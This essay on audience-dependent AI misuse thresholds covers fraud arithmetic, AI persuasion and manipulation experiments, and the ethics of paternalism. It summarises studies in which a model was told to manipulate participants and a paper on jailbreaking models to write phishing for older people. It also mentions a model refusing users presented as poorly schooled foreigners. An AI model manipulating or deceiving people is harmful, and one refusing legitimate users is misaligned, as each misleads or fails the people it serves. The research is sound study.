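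A simple ranking of languages would be misleading because people's ability to check a claim depends on whether someone has checked that particular claim in a language they read. Polish has far more speakers than Irish, fact-checkers of its own, and 248 YouTube reviewers to Irish's three. Yet an older Polish immigrant in Ireland who reads little English may find it harder to check a rumour about a Dublin hospital than any Irish speaker does, because fact-checkers in Warsaw have little reason to investigate it.

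### Using bilingual people to find the cause

Comparing Tamil speakers with English speakers can't separate the effect of language from differences in schooling, wealth or politics. To avoid this problem, researchers could recruit people who read both languages equally well and show them recent true and false claims, choosing the language of each claim at random. Participants would have ten minutes to check using their own phones. Because the same people would judge claims in both languages, a consistent gap between the languages couldn't come from their general skill.

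The researchers would then pay fact-checkers to translate their findings on a random half of the claims into Tamil. Suppose participants judged 70% of claims correctly in English, 60% in Tamil without the translations, and 68% in Tamil with them. A lack of corrections in Tamil would explain most of the gap, and paying for translation might protect people better than a stricter threshold for the model. If the translations made no difference, the number of fact-checkers would not reliably indicate who needs protection.

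The experiment would have to include people who read only Tamil, since bilingual participants can switch to English when a search fails. Some participants would see each claim in a public feed, and others would get it as a forwarded message, with or without a tip line that answers in their language. For the results to inform a threshold, half of the false claims should come from the newest model and half from human writers. For scams, researchers running the test calls proposed earlier could also vary whether the bank's fraud line answers in Tamil.

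## Whether AI widens the differences between audiences

A threshold based on marginal risk concerns only what a model adds, so a developer needs to know whether AI makes deception more successful, more frequent or more harmful in some groups than in others. Counts of who falls for scams today can't show this, because they may reflect differences that existed before AI. The nurse's mother in Dublin, for example, may well believe more false rumours than her daughter does, but that could have been true before either had heard of chatbots.

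### Base rates and added risk

Suppose fraudsters spend a year trying to deceive a million people. Of these, 900,000 can check a message fairly easily and 100,000 can't. Without AI, 2% of the good checkers and 6% of the poor checkers fall for a scam. The table shows four ways AI might change those rates.

| What AI does | Good checkers | Poor checkers | Average rise | Largest rise | Gap between groups |
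|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes scams that mainly fool poor checkers | 2% to 3% | 6% to 12% | 1.5 points | 6 points | grows from 4 points to 9 |
| Makes scams slightly better for everyone | 2% to 3% | 6% to 7% | 1 point | 1 point | stays at 4 |
| Removes the clues that good checkers relied on | 2% to 6% | 6% to 7% | 3.7 points | 4 points | shrinks to 1 |
| Doubles the number of attempts | 2% to about 4% | 6% to about 12% | 2.4 points | 6 points | grows to 8 |

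In the first row, AI adds 9,000 victims among the good checkers and 6,000 among the poor checkers. If the limit is 2 points of added risk, the model passes a rule based on the average increase, which is 1.5 points, but fails a rule based on the increase for the most exposed group, which is 6 points. In the second row, it passes both rules, although poor checkers still fall for scams more than twice as often as good checkers. If that gap is unjust, it is a reason to improve banks and fact-checkers, but not to hold back this model.

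The third row fails both rules, and the group that checks well is the most exposed. A developer that had tested only people who check poorly would have measured a rise of 1 point and released the model.

In the last row, AI makes scams cheaper to produce but no more convincing, so fraudsters send twice as many. That adds about 2 points among good checkers and 6 among poor ones. A laboratory test that shows each participant one message would find no effect. Sending more scams multiplies any existing difference between the audiences, so the base rate does matter here.

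Odds ratios, which researchers often use to compare the odds of an outcome with and without AI, can also mislead. If AI raises the share of victims in one group from 2% to 3%, it multiplies the odds by about 1.5. The same odds ratio would raise the share among people who check poorly from 6% to 8.8%, an increase of 2.8 percentage points rather than 1. A finding that AI has "the same effect" in two groups may therefore still mean quite different numbers of extra victims.

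The comparison also depends on how much each group loses when a scam succeeds. Suppose a good checker who falls for a scam loses $1,000, a poor checker loses $4,000, and the limit is $20 of added loss per person. In the second row of the table, AI then adds $10 per good checker and $40 per poor checker, or $13 on average. The model passes the average rule but fails the other because the added loss per poor checker exceeds $20, even though AI raised the scam success rate equally in both groups.

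In the first row, the added loss is $10 per good checker and $240 per poor checker. The average is $33, so the model now fails both rules. But a developer who multiplied the average rise (1.5 points) by the average loss ($1,300) would leave out the covariance in the risk sum, get $19.50, and conclude that the model had passed.

AI may also make victims lose more to each successful scam, for instance by keeping up a false friendship for weeks. If a poor checker's loss rose from $4,000 to $5,000 in the second row, the group's yearly loss per member would rise from $240 to $350. The increase would be $110 instead of $40, because the 6% who would have fallen for a scam anyway would also lose more. A group's base rate can be left out of the calculation only if AI changes just the success rate of each attempt.

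### Google DeepMind's experiments in three countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States (3,749), the UK (3,590) and India (2,762). Each country had three experiments, one each on policy, finance and health. In the policy experiments, participants said how much they supported a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements.

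Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that argued for one side, and the rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. For half of the chat participants, the researchers had told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt. For the other half, they had given it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their bonus.

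The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned the intended way moved at least half of the remaining distance. They counted a switch if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. These are the shares, calculated from the study's counts:

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
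| Finance, switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Health and finance show the difference between a base rate and an added effect. Among people who talked to the manipulative AI, beliefs strengthened more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%). But the cards alone strengthened beliefs 58% of the time in health, so the AI added about 1 point there and 32 points in finance. A developer who looked only at the manipulative AI's rates would worry more about health, although the AI added far more in finance. The added effect can also be negative, since the model with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer beliefs about health than the cards did.

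Part of this contrast may come from the materials. The health cards took the form of customer reviews, which people may find more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants also rated the chatbot as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

The effect on actions was smaller. In finance, 52% of those who read cards staked some of their bonus, compared with 62% of those who interacted with the manipulative AI. In health, 10% of those who read cards gave up some of their bonus for a supplement, compared with 11% of those who interacted with the manipulative AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

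In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked it to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when they hadn't. Yet the two versions changed about the same number of people's minds. A developer therefore can't tell from checking transcripts for manipulative tactics how strongly an audience will react, or which audience will react most.

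### What the country comparison can show

Akbulut and colleagues also compared the countries on four outcomes for each of three subjects. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed significantly from each other in 5 of 12. The researchers conclude that results from one region may not hold in another, which is a fair warning to developers that test only in the West.

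The Indian results are mixed, however. In health and policy, Indian participants were more willing to sign, donate or pay, but their beliefs strengthened less often. Someone could therefore cite the same experiment to argue that Indians are easier to manipulate or that they are harder to manipulate.

These comparisons also don't show that AI's own effect differs by country, because the researchers pooled all the conditions, including the cards. If cards swayed 30% of people in one country and AI swayed 50%, while the figures in another country were 50% and 70%, AI would add 20 points in both. But with a third of participants reading cards, the pooled results would be 43% and 63%, which could be mistaken for a large difference in AI's effect. Pooling can also hide a real difference. If AI raised the share from 40% to 70% in one country and left it at 60% in another, the pooled result would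 be 60% in both.

The materials also differed between countries. Indian participants judged Indian policies and chose between Indian funds with different expected returns. They could stake sums in rupees, which may have meant more or less to them than dollar sums mean to Americans.

Since the researchers assigned conditions at random within each country, their data could show AI's effect in each one. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced that Google DeepMind was releasing everything needed to repeat the experiments, but Akbulut and colleagues describe releasing the data only as an aim. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI's effects between countries yet, and it would be fairly imprecise. If Indians' starting views in the finance experiment resembled everyone else's, only about 170 of them per condition count towards the strengthening result.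 An estimate of how much AI's effect differs between India and the UK could then be wrong by 10 to 12 points in either direction, so it would reveal a very large difference but miss a moderate one.

Even a precise answer would be weak evidence about capacity to verify. In the policy experiments, participants could donate to charities that the researchers had invented, and the researchers forbade them to leave the browser window so that they couldn't look the charities up. This was sensible, but it removed the tools and institutions that differ most between audiences. An Indian participant with no fact-checker in her language was as unable to check the charities as a Londoner with a dozen.

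### Who changes their mind after talking to AI

Experiments on political persuasion are larger and have clearer comparisons. They measure changes of opinion, so they are only indirect evidence about deception.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about political issues. The models moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Those people may have moved further because they had more room to move, not because they were easier to persuade. Someone who starts at 90 can move only 10 points toward full agreement, whereas someone who starts at 20 can move 80.

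The same ceiling appears in Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which tested chatbots during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, Kamala Harris supporters who were not already certain to vote became about 5 points more likely to vote after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot than after talking to a pro-Trump one. Among those already certain, the difference was half a point. Arguments about candidates mostly persuaded the other side's supporters. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

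Lin and colleagues also compared people within each country who had talked to opposing chatbots, which gives a better comparison between countries than the pooled one. The share of Americans who said they would vote for a candidate was 2 to 3 points higher when the chatbot argued for that candidate instead of the rival. The difference was 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. The American and Canadian uncertainty ranges don't overlap, so the effect probably did differ between those two experiments.

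But the difference may have more to do with the elections than with the voters. Most Americans had firm views on Trump by 2024, while the Canadian candidates had led their parties for less time, so voters may have had more to learn about them. Nothing suggests that Canadians are three times worse than Americans at checking claims. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

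None of this shows how much AI adds to human persuasion, the relevant baseline where con artists and campaigners are already at work. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared the two in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study of 4,055 people in the UK. Each participant discussed a policy, such as a tax or transport proposal, by text with an AI or a person, without being told which. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, some of them world champions.

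The researchers then checked whether this advantage varied with 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded, covering demographic, political and psychological traits. Only two made a significant difference:

- **Initial opinion.** The AI's advantage was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable. The researchers note that the ceiling may explain part of this.
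- **Knowledge of the issue.** The advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more.

The second result is the best evidence so far that AI widens a gap related to checking. People who know little about a subject are less able to spot a false claim about it, and AI's gain was larger with them than with well-informed people, but only 1.3 times as large, compared with six times in the first row of the table above. An average rule and a most-exposed-group rule give different answers only when the limit falls between the average and the worst group's result, and at a ratio of 1.3 those two are close together.

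Another finding may explain why knowledge helped so little. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. If hardly anyone can spot false claims during a conversation, skilled people can't do much better than others. Differences might be larger outside the chat, where some people have sources to check.

The other 12 characteristics could still matter. Subgroups are smaller than the whole sample, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference of a point or two. The participants were also fluent in English and had signed up for paid online studies, so they were unlikely to include poor readers. The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it did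 no better than debaters they had coached. Poor readers might take in fewer of the AI's claims and so be harder to persuade, or they might give up trying to judge the claims and go along with them.

An AI has to talk at roughly human speed on the telephone, so it may have no such advantage over a skilled con artist. But it can imitate the daughter's voice in the call to the two fathers, and it can make thousands of calls at once.

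The AI's lead was larger when real money was involved. In a further experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers who had experience raising money for the charity increased donations by 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21 pence. In a separate follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading limits the damage from propaganda but hardly helps fraud victims, who have usually paid by then.

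Another fear is that AI will find what each person is most vulnerable to. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the participant, such as age, politics and reasons for holding a view. This increased persuasion by less than half a point on average, which counts against the idea that tailored political arguments will hit some groups especially hard. Fraudsters, however, use a different kind of information. The name of a man's daughter and a recording of her voice are very useful to them, even if his age and politics may not be.

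### AI-written phishing and older people

The test closest to fraud used phishing emails, which try to get people to click a harmful link or hand over private information. Reuters journalists and the researcher Fred Heiding had chatbots write several dozen emails aimed at older people, then chose the nine that seemed most likely to work, according to the Reuters report reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) report sending these emails to 108 older volunteers in California, 12 of whom (11%) clicked on a link. With so few volunteers, the true rate for people like them could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

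To show that AI widens the gap between old and young, researchers would need to know how often each group clicks on AI-written emails and how often each clicks on human-written ones. Heiding and Lermen tested only older volunteers, and only with AI-written emails. They describe older people as especially vulnerable, and they may be right for other reasons, but their experiment can't show it.

The older volunteers clicked on 12 of the 268 emails they received, or 4.5%. Companies that send simulated phishing emails to their own employees succeed slightly more often, with 5.8% of emails, according to figures from the security firm Proofpoint cited in the Reuters report. The 11% figure is the share of volunteers who clicked, and most volunteers received more than one email, so comparing it with 5.8% makes older people look twice as easy to fool. Neither comparison means much, since the emails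 were different and the volunteers knew they had joined a study about email.

How much risk AI adds for a group depends on what phishing emails the group would have received without it. In an earlier experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 101 people received emails of several kinds. They clicked on 12% of ordinary phishing emails in a control group, 54% of those that human experts had written for them personally, and 54% of those that an AI had written after looking up information about them. AI therefore raised the click rate by 42 percentage points over ordinary phishing, but its only advantage over an expert was speed. Attackers may already have found it worthwhile to have an expert write to a company director, but not to a pensioner with modest savings. If AI makes personalized attacks cheap, it would then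 add more to the pensioner's risk, even if both are equally good at spotting them.

Fraudsters' use of AI suggests that this route matters. Three people who had escaped or left forced labour in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, to play roles and to answer victims' questions. Translation lets foreign fraudsters write to people they previously couldn't. These people may have had a low base rate of fraud because few fraudsters knew their language, and they may have few fact-checkers or fraud lines to turn to. AI therefore plausibly harms speakers of smaller languages more than other groups, but no one has measured whether it does.

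### Separating better scams from more scams

An easy first step would be to calculate AI's effect separately for each country in Google DeepMind's data. Researchers would need two linked experiments to determine whether AI widens the differences between audiences for fraud, because a test with one message per person can't detect the harm from cheaper and more frequent attempts.

The first experiment would fix the number of scam attempts, like the test calls proposed earlier. Researchers would sort volunteers into good and poor checkers with a short practical test of whether they can find out if a message is genuine. Each volunteer would get real money to lose or keep. Half, chosen at random, would face a skilled human fraudster, and the rest would face the same fraudster using the newest model. Everyone would be free to ring a relative, search the web or call a bank. The researchers would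 then compare how many percentage points the model adds to the scam success rate among good checkers and among poor ones.

A study would need about 660 people in each of the four combinations to detect the difference in the first row of the table, between a rise of 6 points and a rise of 1. It would need about 3,650 in each, or 14,600 in all, to show that the rises are equal to within 2 points, as in the second row. Showing that AI widens the gap a great deal is therefore easier than showing that it widens it little or not at all.

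In the second experiment, teams playing fraudsters would decide whom to contact, how often and how much to ask for. Researchers would give several dozen teams the same hours, budget and pool of volunteers, and let a random half use the model. The outcome would be the money lost per member of each group, which combines all three terms of the risk sum. Some volunteers should speak a language that none of the teams know, because translation could make the greatest difference for them.

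If poor checkers' losses rose much more than good checkers' in both experiments, AI would be making scams that work especially well on poor checkers, and a threshold tested on average people would miss this effect. If the gap appeared only when teams chose their targets, AI would be widening it through the volume of calls, and limits on mass calling might do more good than a stricter test of persuasiveness. If losses rose by the same amount in both groups, the average rule and the most-exposed-group rule would give the same result, and developers could test on whichever group was easier to recruit.

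## When protecting an audience is paternalistic

Suppose researchers ran those two experiments and found that a voice model adds far more fraud against older people, or against people in one country, than against others. The developer could then limit what those people may use or see. Some of them would object that they are adults and never asked for protection. Better measurements can't answer that objection, because it is about whom the limit restrains, for whose sake and why.

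### Interfering for someone's own good

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another if:

1. the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. that person has not consented to it; and
3. the first party acts only because it believes the act will benefit that person or keep them from harm.

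Dworkin himself wonders whether "only" is too strong, since a legislature may pass a law partly to protect people from themselves and partly for other reasons. The definition also leaves open whether paternalism is wrong, so someone who calls a limit paternalistic still has to say what is bad about it.

Much depends on whether the person knows what he is doing. Dworkin uses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk across a damaged bridge, whom nobody can warn because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force, but only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the soft view. It allows others to intervene to inform someone who isn't acting fully voluntarily, but they must respect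 the voluntary choice he then makes. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) also defines soft paternalism by whether the person chose the action in a "substantially voluntary way".

The father who pays a caller posing as his daughter thinks he is helping her, so he hasn't chosen to give money to a stranger. A bank acts as a soft paternalist when it holds his transfer for a day, tells him about cloned voices, and then completes the transfer if he still wants it to. If he reached his daughter, learned the truth and still decided to send the caller the money out of pity, a bank that refused for his own good would be a hard paternalist.

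Force is acceptable in Mill's example because the language barrier prevents anyone from explaining the danger. If someone at the riverside spoke Japanese, a soft paternalist would have no reason to grab the man. Similarly, a developer that can warn people in their own language has a much weaker case for taking a tool away from them.

Limits on businesses can be paternalistic too. A ban on making cigarettes restrains the manufacturer, but Dworkin classes it as paternalistic because informed smokers accept the harm. A ban on polluting the air is not paternalistic, since the people who breathe the air never agreed to the pollution.

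### Four limits

Refusing to help a fraudster clone a voice is like the ban on pollution. It restrains the fraudster, but not for his own good. It takes away nothing the father wants, since he doesn't want to hear a stranger imitate his daughter. So the refusal is no more paternalistic than a law against fraud, however well the father can check a call. An honest narrator loses a few minutes proving that a speaker agreed to the cloning, but the requirement is there to protect other people.

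Blocking the same function can be paternalistic towards someone else. Suppose a widow asks for a copy of her late husband's voice, and the developer refuses because it thinks the copy would prolong her grief. This is hard paternalism, because she knows the voice would be artificial and the developer is restricting her for her own good. If it had refused because her husband never agreed to the copying, it would have been acting for his sake, and she would have to object on grounds other than paternalism.

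Withholding a voice tool from a whole country because its people seem easy to fool is harder to classify. Suppose 500,000 people there would use the tool, 500 of them for fraud. The developer would turn away 999 honest users for every fraudster. It isn't doing this for the honest users' own good, so on Dworkin's definition it doesn't treat them paternalistically. They can still complain that they can't use the tool because of other people's crimes, and that fraudsters abroad will keep trying to defraud their parents by phone.

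But the tool would also have made things that people in that country wanted to hear, such as audiobooks, sermons and jokes in a politician's voice. A developer that withholds a parody because listeners might take it seriously is being paternalistic towards people who would have chosen to hear it. A limit by language also affects people in other countries. A rule against cloned voices in Tamil, meant to protect villagers in Tamil Nadu, would also stop a dentist in Toronto from making one for her family.

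Giving older users a more restricted chatbot is the clearest case of paternalism among the four, because the user is the audience. Suppose the chatbot won't discuss investments with anyone over 70. When a retired accountant asks about bond funds, it suggests that he talk to his family. If he can't lift the restriction by showing that he understands the risk, it is hard paternalism. Some people over 70 have dementia and can't follow a warning, and a soft paternalist could justify restricting them. But if they are one in ten of the older users, the other nine lose the service because of an illness they don't have. A restricted version for teenagers is easier to defend. As Dworkin reads him, Mill put the burden of proof on opponents of paternalism when it is directed at a child, but on its supporters when it is directed at an adult of sound mind.

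If the accountant turns on the restriction himself, perhaps because his memory has begun to fail, he has consented to it, so Dworkin's second condition no longer holds.

Labelling AI content for everyone interferes least. A true label removes no options and gives sceptical and trusting listeners the same information. It can still count as paternalism in a looser sense. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend what they call libertarian paternalism. Sunstein includes warnings and disclosures among "nudges", which steer people towards choices that serve their own goals without forbidding any. A label that only informs doesn't meet the first condition of Dworkin's definition, though a platform that hid labelled videos from one group of users would meet it.

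The same distinction applies to misuse thresholds. If a developer delays a voice model for everybody because it would add too much fraud against people who can't check a call, it restricts users to protect third parties, which isn't paternalistic. If it delays a chatbot because the chatbot would mislead some of its own users, people who could have handled it go without it to protect people who couldn't. That is partly paternalistic and needs a better defence. The most-exposed-group rule is therefore easier to defend for scams than for bad advice.

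### Whether hearers should judge for themselves

Opponents of limits that depend on the audience can draw on T. M. Scanlon's 1972 argument about free speech. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, a handout for a philosophy of law course, quotes its central principle, which Scanlon named after Mill. Under this principle, a government may not restrict speech on the grounds that hearers would come to hold false beliefs, or that they would do something harmful because the speech had convinced them it was worth doing. Governments may still restrict speech for other reasons. For example, they can stop a march because it blocks an ambulance, but not because onlookers might find the marchers persuasive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains, the theory constrains the laws a state may make and doesn't treat free speech as an individual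 right.

Applied to AI, the argument would run as follows:

1. A government is legitimate only if citizens can accept its authority and still see themselves as equal, autonomous and rational.
2. An autonomous person decides for himself what to believe and how to weigh reasons.
3. He therefore can't let the government keep things from him on the ground that he would believe something false.
4. A limit that depends on the audience keeps things from a group on exactly that ground.
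5. So a legitimate government can't impose such a limit.
6. Developers that decide what hundreds of millions of people can hear should follow the same rule.

Scanlon argued for the first three steps. The last one is an addition, and it is doubtful because a company can't jail anyone and its customers can go elsewhere. But a person who speaks a language with few speakers may have only one or two capable models to choose from, and has no vote in how their developers run them.

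The fourth step fails for the cloned-voice refusal because a developer who gives a fraudster a cloned voice is supplying him with equipment, not trying to persuade him of anything. In 1972 Scanlon allowed restrictions on speech that gives people means rather than reasons.

The third step has a bigger problem. The fraudster's call harms the father by giving him a false belief and leading him to pay because he thinks paying is worthwhile. Scanlon's principle excludes both kinds of harm. Under a literal reading, the state could not cite the father's loss to justify a law against the call itself.

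In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) takes a similar view of his own principle, calling the appeal to hearers' autonomy a mistake because it is "implausibly broad". His example is false advertising, which governments may be able to ban without threatening any interest that free speech protects. He keeps the principle for public discourse, where people discuss how to govern themselves. People have an important interest in making up their own minds there, and a government that could ban speech for causing false beliefs would plainly threaten that interest. Godfrey-Smith (2026) still uses Scanlon's 1972 article to connect autonomy with broad tolerance of expression, but notes that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

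Scanlon's later test separates fraud from propaganda. Blocking cloned voices in calls asking for money doesn't stop anybody from making up their mind about a question they care about. But if a developer stops its chatbot from discussing a government's record in one country because people there supposedly believe anything, it does what the surviving principle rules out for governments. If that country has no independent newspaper, the chatbot may be one of the few sources of criticism its users can reach, so the restriction would do the most damage where people have the fewest ways to check claims.

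The philosopher Seana Shiffrin offers opponents an argument that doesn't depend on free speech. According to *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (Fox, 2019), she calls behaviour paternalistic when someone substitutes their own judgment or agency for another person's, on matters properly under that person's control, because they think their own is better in some respect. Unlike Dworkin, she doesn't require the paternalist to be acting for the other person's good.

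Shiffrin doesn't think paternalism requires a loss of freedom either. In Fox's example, Angus is trying to give up smoking, and his brother buys every packet of Angus's favourite brand in the local shops each morning. The brother takes away nothing that Angus has a right to, but he still treats him like a child. On Shiffrin's account, developers can't excuse similar conduct by pointing out that nobody has a right to their products. Deciding whether to trust a message is the hearer's business, and a developer that quietly removes messages because it thinks itself a better judge takes over that decision.

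### Deception and the control of evidence

The best reply to Shiffrin's argument is that the fraudster has already taken over the father's decision. The father can judge only by what he hears, and the fraudster has chosen that to make paying seem right. A developer that refuses to copy the voice doesn't replace the father's judgment with its own. He remains free to help his daughter, ignore strangers or give his money away.

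This reply works only for deception. A chatbot that argues for a tax cut with true and relevant facts gives people reasons they can judge for themselves, even if many of them change their minds. If a developer used the attitude shifts in persuasion experiments to decide which countries get a weaker chatbot, it could end up protecting people from being convinced by accurate arguments. It would have a stronger case if it measured how often people came to believe false claims or paid an impostor.

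It also helps if the developer can recognise the deception without deciding who is right. Someone can document whether a speaker agreed to have her voice copied, but the audience may be arguing about whether a claim about a government's record is misleading.

Other philosophers defend some control over what people learn, even when nobody is deceiving them. *Science communication paternalism and spillovers* (2025) describes Alvin Goldman's 1991 example of a judge who keeps evidence from a jury, such as hearsay or a defendant's past crimes, so that the jurors are more likely to reach the truth. According to Shevchenko's Russian-language article *Epistemic Paternalism and Akrasia* (2022), Goldman compared this to a parent hiding dangerous toys. People who fear that AI developers see them as children may object to that comparison.

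Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, argues that asking people first won't work because they overestimate their own reasoning and see why others need help but not why they do. Americans' overconfidence in judging headlines supports him to some extent. Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, reports that Ahlstrom-Vij considers an interference justified only if the reasons concerning what people believe don't conflict with any other reasons. Telling an older man that software can copy voices passes this test because it improves his beliefs and protects his savings. Hiding a true report about a failing bank to keep him from panicking and withdrawing his money fails because it would keep him ignorant, even though it might protect his savings.

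Emma Bullock, whose objection Croce discusses, thinks this condition would rule out every interference, because interfering with a competent adult's inquiry always violates his control over his own life. That violation is a reason against interfering, so the reasons never all favor interfering. A defender has to weigh the benefit against the violation. Croce replies that competence is less clear than Bullock assumes. He imagines a recruiter, Jerry, who doesn't know he is biased against women, and a colleague who gives him CVs without names. Croce doubts that Jerry is competent to decide how to conduct this particular inquiry.

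Jerry's case is persuasive because his bias harms the applicants, which gives his colleague a good reason to act even if she thinks he is competent. If a bias harms nobody else, the argument would justify too much, because nearly everybody has biases they don't know about. If that made people incompetent, a developer could call any restriction soft paternalism.

The jury is also an unusual audience. A judge who withholds evidence isn't only protecting the jurors, because a wrong verdict may send someone else to prison. The rules are public, lawyers can dispute them and a higher court can correct the judge. Jurors get most of the evidence they are meant to use in the courtroom, so the judge has a fair idea of what they know. A developer doesn't have a fair idea of what millions of users know. *Science communication paternalism and spillovers* argues that people who withhold evidence without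 knowing what their audience knows can easily do damage, because a fact that misleads someone about one question may help them answer another. Suppose a chatbot for older users avoids talking about crime so as not to frighten them. They may worry less about burglars, but they will also be less likely to learn that a caller can fake a relative's voice.

So Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij give developers some support for correcting errors people can't see in themselves, but little for keeping true information from a whole age group or country.

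### The insult in being protected

A limit can insult people even if it helps them. Elizabeth Anderson raised this objection in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) against "luck egalitarians", philosophers who think society should compensate people for undeserved bad luck. She imagined the letters a State Equality Board would have to send with the money. TheCollector's *Elizabeth Anderson* quotes the letter to disabled people, in which the board explains that their disabilities "make your life less worth living than the lives of normal people". Anderson objects to this reason for helping them, not to the help itself.

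Anderson applies the same thought to paternalistic laws. The political theorist Amy Gutmann had suggested to her that a seat belt law is no great insult if the state passes it democratically. Anderson agrees about seat belts, because the law limits only a trivial liberty. When a law limits something more significant, she thinks the state owes citizens "a more dignified explanation" than that Big Brother knows better.

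A developer could test whether a restriction is paternalistic by drafting a letter that explains it to the people it is meant to protect. Suppose the developer wants to demand proof of consent before anyone copies a voice for use in a certain country. If it wrote that people there believe whatever they hear, it would be telling its readers that they are poor judges. It could justify the same demand without saying that by writing that banks there pay out at once and can't recover the money, and that it will drop the demand when they can.

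The polite letter also has to give the developer's real reason. If the developer chose the country because of its staff's impressions and looked up the banks afterwards, it has only hidden the insult. One test is whether the developer would lift the restriction if the banks changed. If it wouldn't, it had some other reason for the restriction.

Rules based on age do worse on this test, because the accountant can't read "users over 70 get a simpler version" as a remark about his surroundings. Rules based on language fall in between. Anderson points out that people with hooked noses would rightly feel insulted if society treated their noses as a defect that deserved compensation, and that most people who identify as members of the Deaf community don't regard deafness as a grievous defect. Irish speakers could similarly say that they lack fact-checkers who use their language, and that the language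 itself is not an impairment. Anderson also wants the remedy to match the injustice. If the injustice is that nobody pays for fact-checking in a language, the obvious remedy is to pay for it, and restricting the language's speakers doesn't correct the injustice.

Help can insult people, just as restrictions can. *Elizabeth Anderson*, a summary of Anderson's article, quotes her complaint about making citizens display "evidence of personal inferiority" to get aid. A chatbot that read its warnings aloud only to people who had declared that they read badly would do this on a small scale. Offering the feature to everyone would avoid the problem and also help people who are driving or have lost their glasses.

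Fox doubts that paternalism involves any special insult. He sees it as an ordinary failure to respect someone, which is less bad when it comes from genuine care for that person. A son who hides his mother's chequebook can say that he was worried about her. Developers can seldom use this excuse convincingly, because they don't know the people concerned and have lawsuits and headlines to worry about. Turner similarly argues that citizens tend not to interpret state paternalism charitably unless the government communicates the right attitude towards them. People have even less reason to be charitable to a foreign company.

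*On the expressive theory of paternalism* instead holds that policies seem insulting under roughly the same conditions as they infringe people's autonomy. If so, a developer could remove most of the insult by letting people lift a restriction. Some would remain, because the accountant would still have to ask for what his daughter gets automatically.

Most of these philosophers were thinking of a state and its own citizens, or of people who know each other. Scholars who study these language communities have complained more about neglect than about paternalism. Erdocia and Walsh object to the shortage of moderators and fact-checkers for small languages, and Keyrouz asked for more human review in Lebanon. Neither complaint supports taking tools away. Over-restriction is also a danger, as Claude 3 Opus showed when it refused requests from users presented as foreigners with little schooling. People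 can reasonably resent both neglect and over-restriction, and a developer that responds to neglect by refusing more requests will restrict them further without fixing the neglect.

It also matters who imposes the restriction. An institution inside Ecuador restricted the use of AI in court cases involving Kichwa and Shuar speakers. If a company in California had made the same rule for its customers in Ecuador, those customers would have had much less chance of changing it. Gutmann's defence of seat belt laws depended on a vote, and no AI developer holds a vote on its rules.

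### Conditions for a limit on an audience

These arguments suggest six conditions under which a developer could limit what reaches a group, or what its members can use, without treating them as incapable:

1. It restrains the deceiver before anyone else, because stopping him for the sake of his victims isn't paternalistic.
2. It informs people where it can and refuses only where information would come too late or fail to reach them, as with the man on the bridge.
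3. It rests on measurements of people's surroundings, such as banks, fraud lines and fact-checkers, so that the developer can state its reason without insulting them.
4. Anyone whom it restricts for their own good can opt out once they understand the danger.
5. People from the group help to design it, since millions of individuals can't each consent.
6. It ends when the group's capacity to verify improves.

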